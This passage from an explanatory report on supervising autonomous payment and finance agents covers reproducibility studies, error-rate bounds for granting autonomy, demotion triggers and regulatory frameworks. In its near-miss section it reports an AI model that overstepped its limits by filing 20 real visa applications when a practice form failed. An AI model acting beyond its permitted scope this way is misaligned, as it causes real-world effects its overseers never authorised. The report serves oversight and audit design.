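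As a crude illustration, suppose a regulator wants all eight entries in the table for a trade the agent made alone, but the firm kept only six, leaving a gap of two. If the client had approved the trade herself, the regulator might need only five, and there would be no gap.

Evidence doesn't come in equal units, so Han also measures the gap in bits. If a decision could have come from eight equally likely sequences of steps, the firm must retain at least log₂ 8 = 3 bits to identify the right one. This is a minimum, because three bits about something irrelevant wouldn't help.

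A firm can close the gap by giving the agent less authority, keeping better records or preserving the system that made the decision. It can also lose evidence when several agents work in sequence. If one agent summarises a hotel's terms and leaves out "non-refundable", later agents can't recover it, and a reviewer can't either unless the firm kept the original terms.

Han's four studies measure reproducibility, not the gap at any real firm, so the formula is more useful for organising an audit than for calculating a score.

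### Four tests of reproducibility

Han first tested whether an AI model's answers change when the company releases a new version. He wrote 32 cases about credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing, then ran each three times on four releases of Claude Opus that spanned 185 days. The second release gave the same usual answer as the first in every case. The third and fourth each matched the first in 29 of the 32 cases (90.6%), and every changed answer was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The changed cases differed between those two releases, so a firm couldn't use the overall rate to identify which past decisions to recheck.

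Firms can also lose the settings they need to repeat a decision. Claude Opus 5 no longer accepts a "temperature" setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. When Han ran a small model locally, setting the temperature to zero made every answer repeatable. Without that setting and with varying random seeds, a single agent gave its usual answer in 91% of runs.

The second study kept the small model but changed how many agents worked on each case. At zero temperature, a single agent and a ten-agent system each gave the same answers every time, but the two agreed on only 16 of 32 cases. A firm that splits one agent into ten specialists may therefore change its policy without editing any rule.

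Larger systems could also look more reliable than they were. With random settings, consistency fell from 91% with one agent to 75% with five, then rose to 88% with forty. But the forty agents had largely stopped distinguishing between cases. They escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, including some that smaller systems had cleared.

In the third study, Han compared two versions of a simple statistical credit model, without using any agents. He fitted the old version to 5,808 real credit records and the update to 7,745, with the same code and thresholds. On 1,937 other applicants, the two versions ranked risk almost equally well, scoring 0.7901 and 0.7899 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but they reached different decisions on 23 of those applicants.

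One of them had a risk score of 0.5580 under the old version and 0.5488 under the update. The new score fell below the 0.55 threshold, which turned a denial into a referral. An auditor with only the new version couldn't reproduce the denial and would get an explanation of the referral instead. With the old version, Han reproduced the denial and tested the reasons given for it. Changing any one of three factors turned the denial into a referral, as expected from those reasons.

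The fourth study gave agents 32 real applications, of which the old credit model had denied 12, referred 10 and approved 10. At zero temperature, a single agent using the small model approved all 32 and produced identical records every time, so it scored perfectly on reproducibility without distinguishing between applicants. With fifty agents and random settings, the same model denied 30 of the 32, while a somewhat larger one referred 30. An auditor should therefore include test cases with different right answers.

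The agents in the second and fourth studies mostly ran on very small models, so their decisions are weak evidence of how well current commercial agents would judge credit. The third study is the most convincing because its model is simple and its sample is much larger. But only 1.2% of its decisions changed, and a firm that updates a model usually wants some decisions to change.

Han may also ask for more than many payments need. Reviewers can't replay a human adviser's reasoning, so they rely on the client file. They can also compare the shoe receipt with the mandate, or redo the rebalancing calculation, without the original model. Preserving the system matters more when the agent used its own judgement, for example to choose between funds or refuse someone credit.

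### Renewing authority after a change

Han argues that firms should renew an agent's authority whenever its model, the arrangement of its agents or the retained evidence materially changes, instead of waiting for a scheduled review. The credit model supports this argument, because its overall accuracy didn't show that 23 decisions had changed. But the four Claude releases were about two months apart on average, and if users had to reconfirm every mandate after each release, many would soon do it without reading.

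The provider can do most of this work by running saved cases through the new version and reviewing those where the answer changes. Reviewing the 23 credit decisions would take just under four hours at ten minutes each. Rerunning 3,000 cases would cost about $1,500, based on the cost of about 49 cents a case that Barton and colleagues reported for Claude Fable 5. Split among 100,000 users, that is 1.5 cents each, but it is far too much for one household that built its own agent.

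Providers can't easily tell in advance whether a change is material, so they should rerun the test cases after any change to the model, instructions, tools or arrangement of agents, and use the results to decide. Until the agent passes, it can ask the user before making purchases that are hard to undo. The user needs to renew the mandate only if the agent would gain wider limits, new data or a new kind of action.

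The provider also has to know that a change is coming. Mondaq (2026) reports that the FCA recommends firms consider negotiating a right to be notified of model updates. The National Law Review describes a case in which a firm had to redesign its product after the underlying model was retired.

### How many clean transactions earn a promotion?

Suppose an agent has made n transactions without a mistake. If its true error rate is p and mistakes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

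(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

An agent therefore needs about 3,000 error-free transactions to show that its error rate is below one in a thousand, which would take 25 years at ten transactions a month. The next table applies the formula to the error rates at which the agent should start asking, under the earlier assumptions.

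| Action | Error rate above which it should ask | Clean transactions needed | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 shoes | 1 in 8 | 24 | Over two months, at ten similar purchases a month |
| £6,000 trade, noticed the same day | 1 in 19 | About 58 | Nearly five years, at one a month |
| £600 hotel stay | 1 in 960 | 2,880 | 720 years, at four a year |
| £60,000 pension transfer | 1 in 19,200 | 57,600 | Not possible |

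The runner can let the agent buy returnable shoes without waiting for statistical proof, since most mistakes would cost her only £5. In the hotel row, even a very good agent could fail the test. An agent that errs once in 10,000 bookings has about a 26% chance of making a mistake in its first 3,000. After one mistake, it would need about 4,700 bookings in total to show an error rate below one in a thousand.

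The record has to include mistakes that someone else stopped. If the agent tries to pay £600 for £60 shoes and the bank declines, the runner loses nothing, but the agent has still made a mistake. Undetected mistakes matter too, because if she notices only half of the agent's mistakes, the upper bound doubles to about 6 ÷ n.

### Pooling records across users

With 1,000 users who each make ten purchases a month, a provider would have 3,000 transactions in about nine days. But many of them may share the same potential faults. If the agent misreads one shop's return terms, it will probably do so for every customer there. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

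n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of transactions in each group and r is the correlation between mistakes within a group. With r = 0.1, 3,000 purchases spread over 1,000 shops count as 2,500 independent trials. The same 3,000 purchases from only ten shops count as about 97, which raises the upper bound on the error rate from 0.12% to about 3%.

An agent with a low average error rate can also serve one group of users badly. If 5% of users have wide feet and the agent gets one in 50 of their orders wrong, those mistakes add only one error per thousand orders overall. The provider should check such groups separately before it raises everyone's limits.

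Each new model also makes the old record less relevant. A user who makes ten purchases a month makes only about 20 between releases two months apart. Even if none has an error, the upper bound on the error rate is still about 14%, slightly too high even for the shoes. Earlier results are still some evidence if the new version gives the same answers on saved cases, but the provider can't simply add the two records together.

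### Decisions too rare to earn autonomy

Most people will transfer a guaranteed pension at most once. Combining results from many savers helps little, because their health, tax and family circumstances differ, and it can take decades to learn whether a transfer was wise. Thousands of successful shoe purchases are not evidence that an agent can judge a pension. A dishonest provider could use such purchases to win trust before a large theft, just as some marketplace sellers collect good reviews on cheap items before cheating buyers on expensive ones.

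A developer should run simulated transfers before its agent helps with real ones, because they can expose faults cheaply. But passing 57,600 simulated cases would put an upper limit on the error rate only for cases like those the developer thought to include.

Making the decision safer is usually easier than proving that the agent will get it right. If the guest lets the agent book only rooms with free cancellation, and she gets a message in time to cancel, the unrecoverable loss may fall from £600 to almost nothing. She can then reasonably let it book alone after a few good stays. The pension transfer has no equivalent safeguard, so the agent should stay at the *assist* level.

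### When to lower an agent's authority

Promotion should be slower than demotion, because a needless demotion means the user has to answer a few extra questions, while a late one could cost her £600. The principal or provider can set the triggers before the agent starts.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to use a card or account outside its mandate | Suspend all payments and investigate |
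| It buys something non-refundable without noticing the terms | Require approval for non-refundable purchases |
| The model, tools or instructions change | Require approval for costly actions until it passes the saved cases |
| Part of the audit trail is missing | Require approval until the records are complete |
| The user loses her job | Lower the spending caps and reassess investments |
| Reviewers keep having to correct the same mistake | Require approval for that task, then fix the agent |

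The last trigger reflects an FCA concern. Mondaq reports that a firm shouldn't rely too heavily on people to catch a model's bad outcomes, and should consider whether the model or its deployment needs to change.

For cheap, frequent purchases, a single mistake is weak evidence that an agent's error rate is too high. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 purchases, but only about a 2% chance of making four or more. If an agent is supposed to stay at 1%, four mistakes in 100 purchases would therefore be a reasonable threshold for lowering its authority. One serious case of overreach should be enough to lower it, because the same fault could affect other kinds of payment.

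The demotion has to take effect in the payment software. In May 2026, more than 400 people discussed AI incidents at a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that isolating one computer may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent can reach other tools and services. Workshop participants thought revoking the agent's credentials was one of the measures that needed more attention.

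### Sampling, near misses and outside audits

A provider has to check purchases itself rather than wait for complaints, because customers may never notice that they overpaid. Suppose its agents make 10,000 purchases a month. If a reviewer checks 300 at random and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. At two minutes each, those checks take ten hours. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 100 hours.

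The reviewer should also check riskier purchases, such as those that are non-refundable, from a new seller or just below a cap. The reviewer will find more problems in this sample, but the provider has to keep it separate from the random one when estimating the overall error rate. Neither the agent nor its developers should know in advance which purchases the reviewer will choose.

A *near miss* is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice version of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The State Department processed none of them. In the same way, a shopping agent could place a real order when a test checkout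 breaks.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that a near-miss report should cover the assignment, the boundary crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. If the runner's agent tried to buy a £180 pair, the report would include her £65 mandate, the attempted payment, the saved product page, the wallet's refusal and the fact that nothing was lost. Other firms could then test whether their agents make the same mistake.

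In October, the FCA said its existing rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. The limit to significant cases matters because an agent with a million users could produce thousands of declined payments a month. A firm could report totals for ordinary refusals and describe each case where an agent tried to get around a control.

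The United States has focused on AI developers. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force told them to disclose incidents immediately. On 16 October, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for dealing with serious actions that highly capable agents take without instructions. Eurasia Review notes that these mainly cover training and evaluation, so they may do little to help a shopper whose agent overspends.

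An independent auditor can check whether the firm's records and reviews are adequate. She could choose 50 transactions, reconstruct each one from the retained evidence, and submit some orders that the controls should reject. The provider shouldn't choose the transactions, and the auditor's fee shouldn't depend on the result. She could also issue the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose.

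### What supervisors and voluntary frameworks expect

The FCA published its findings on good and poor AI practice on 19 October 2026. They include 20 short case studies and create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Good practice includes continuous monitoring and clearly defined triggers for escalating problems to a person. The National Law Review reports that some firms had no structured approach to testing and governance, which left gaps in their audit records. Others accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them.

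The Paypers also reports that some firms didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, and that the FCA wants "continuous, conditional assurance" for agents. This is close to Han's argument for renewed authority. But the FCA leaves firms to decide what is proportionate, so it doesn't specify how many clean transactions are needed before a firm can raise an agent's authority.

US bank regulators have long had more detailed guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. Under the 2011 version, SR 11-7, people independent of a model's developers should validate it, and banks should keep monitoring its results. The revised version, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI, as Han points out. Banks must still explain why they refuse a loan. They could also sensibly apply the principles of SR 11-7 to agents.

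The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) takes a more mechanical approach. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and authority to act. An agent goes in the high-risk tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at the highest of Feng's autonomy levels. Controls range from documentation and audit logs in the low tier to third-party validation in the high tier.

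| Approach | Status | Does it cover agents? | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA findings | Examples under existing rules | Yes, at regulated firms | Continuously |
| US model-risk guidance | Guidance for banks | No | Periodically, in proportion to risk |
| TrustX tiers | Voluntary | Yes, those a company builds itself | When capabilities, tools or deployment change |
| Han's proposal | Academic | Yes, in finance | After any material change |

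The TrustX tiers are too coarse to set limits on individual payments. The amount at stake isn't one of the twelve dimensions, and "full transaction execution authority" scores a 3, so an agent that can buy only returnable £65 shoes would probably be in the same tier as one that can transfer pensions. The rules also use an average score, but it almost never affects the result, because an agent can reach the low tier only by scoring 1 on every dimension. Scoring each kind of action separately and including the unrecoverable loss would make the tiers much more useful for payments.
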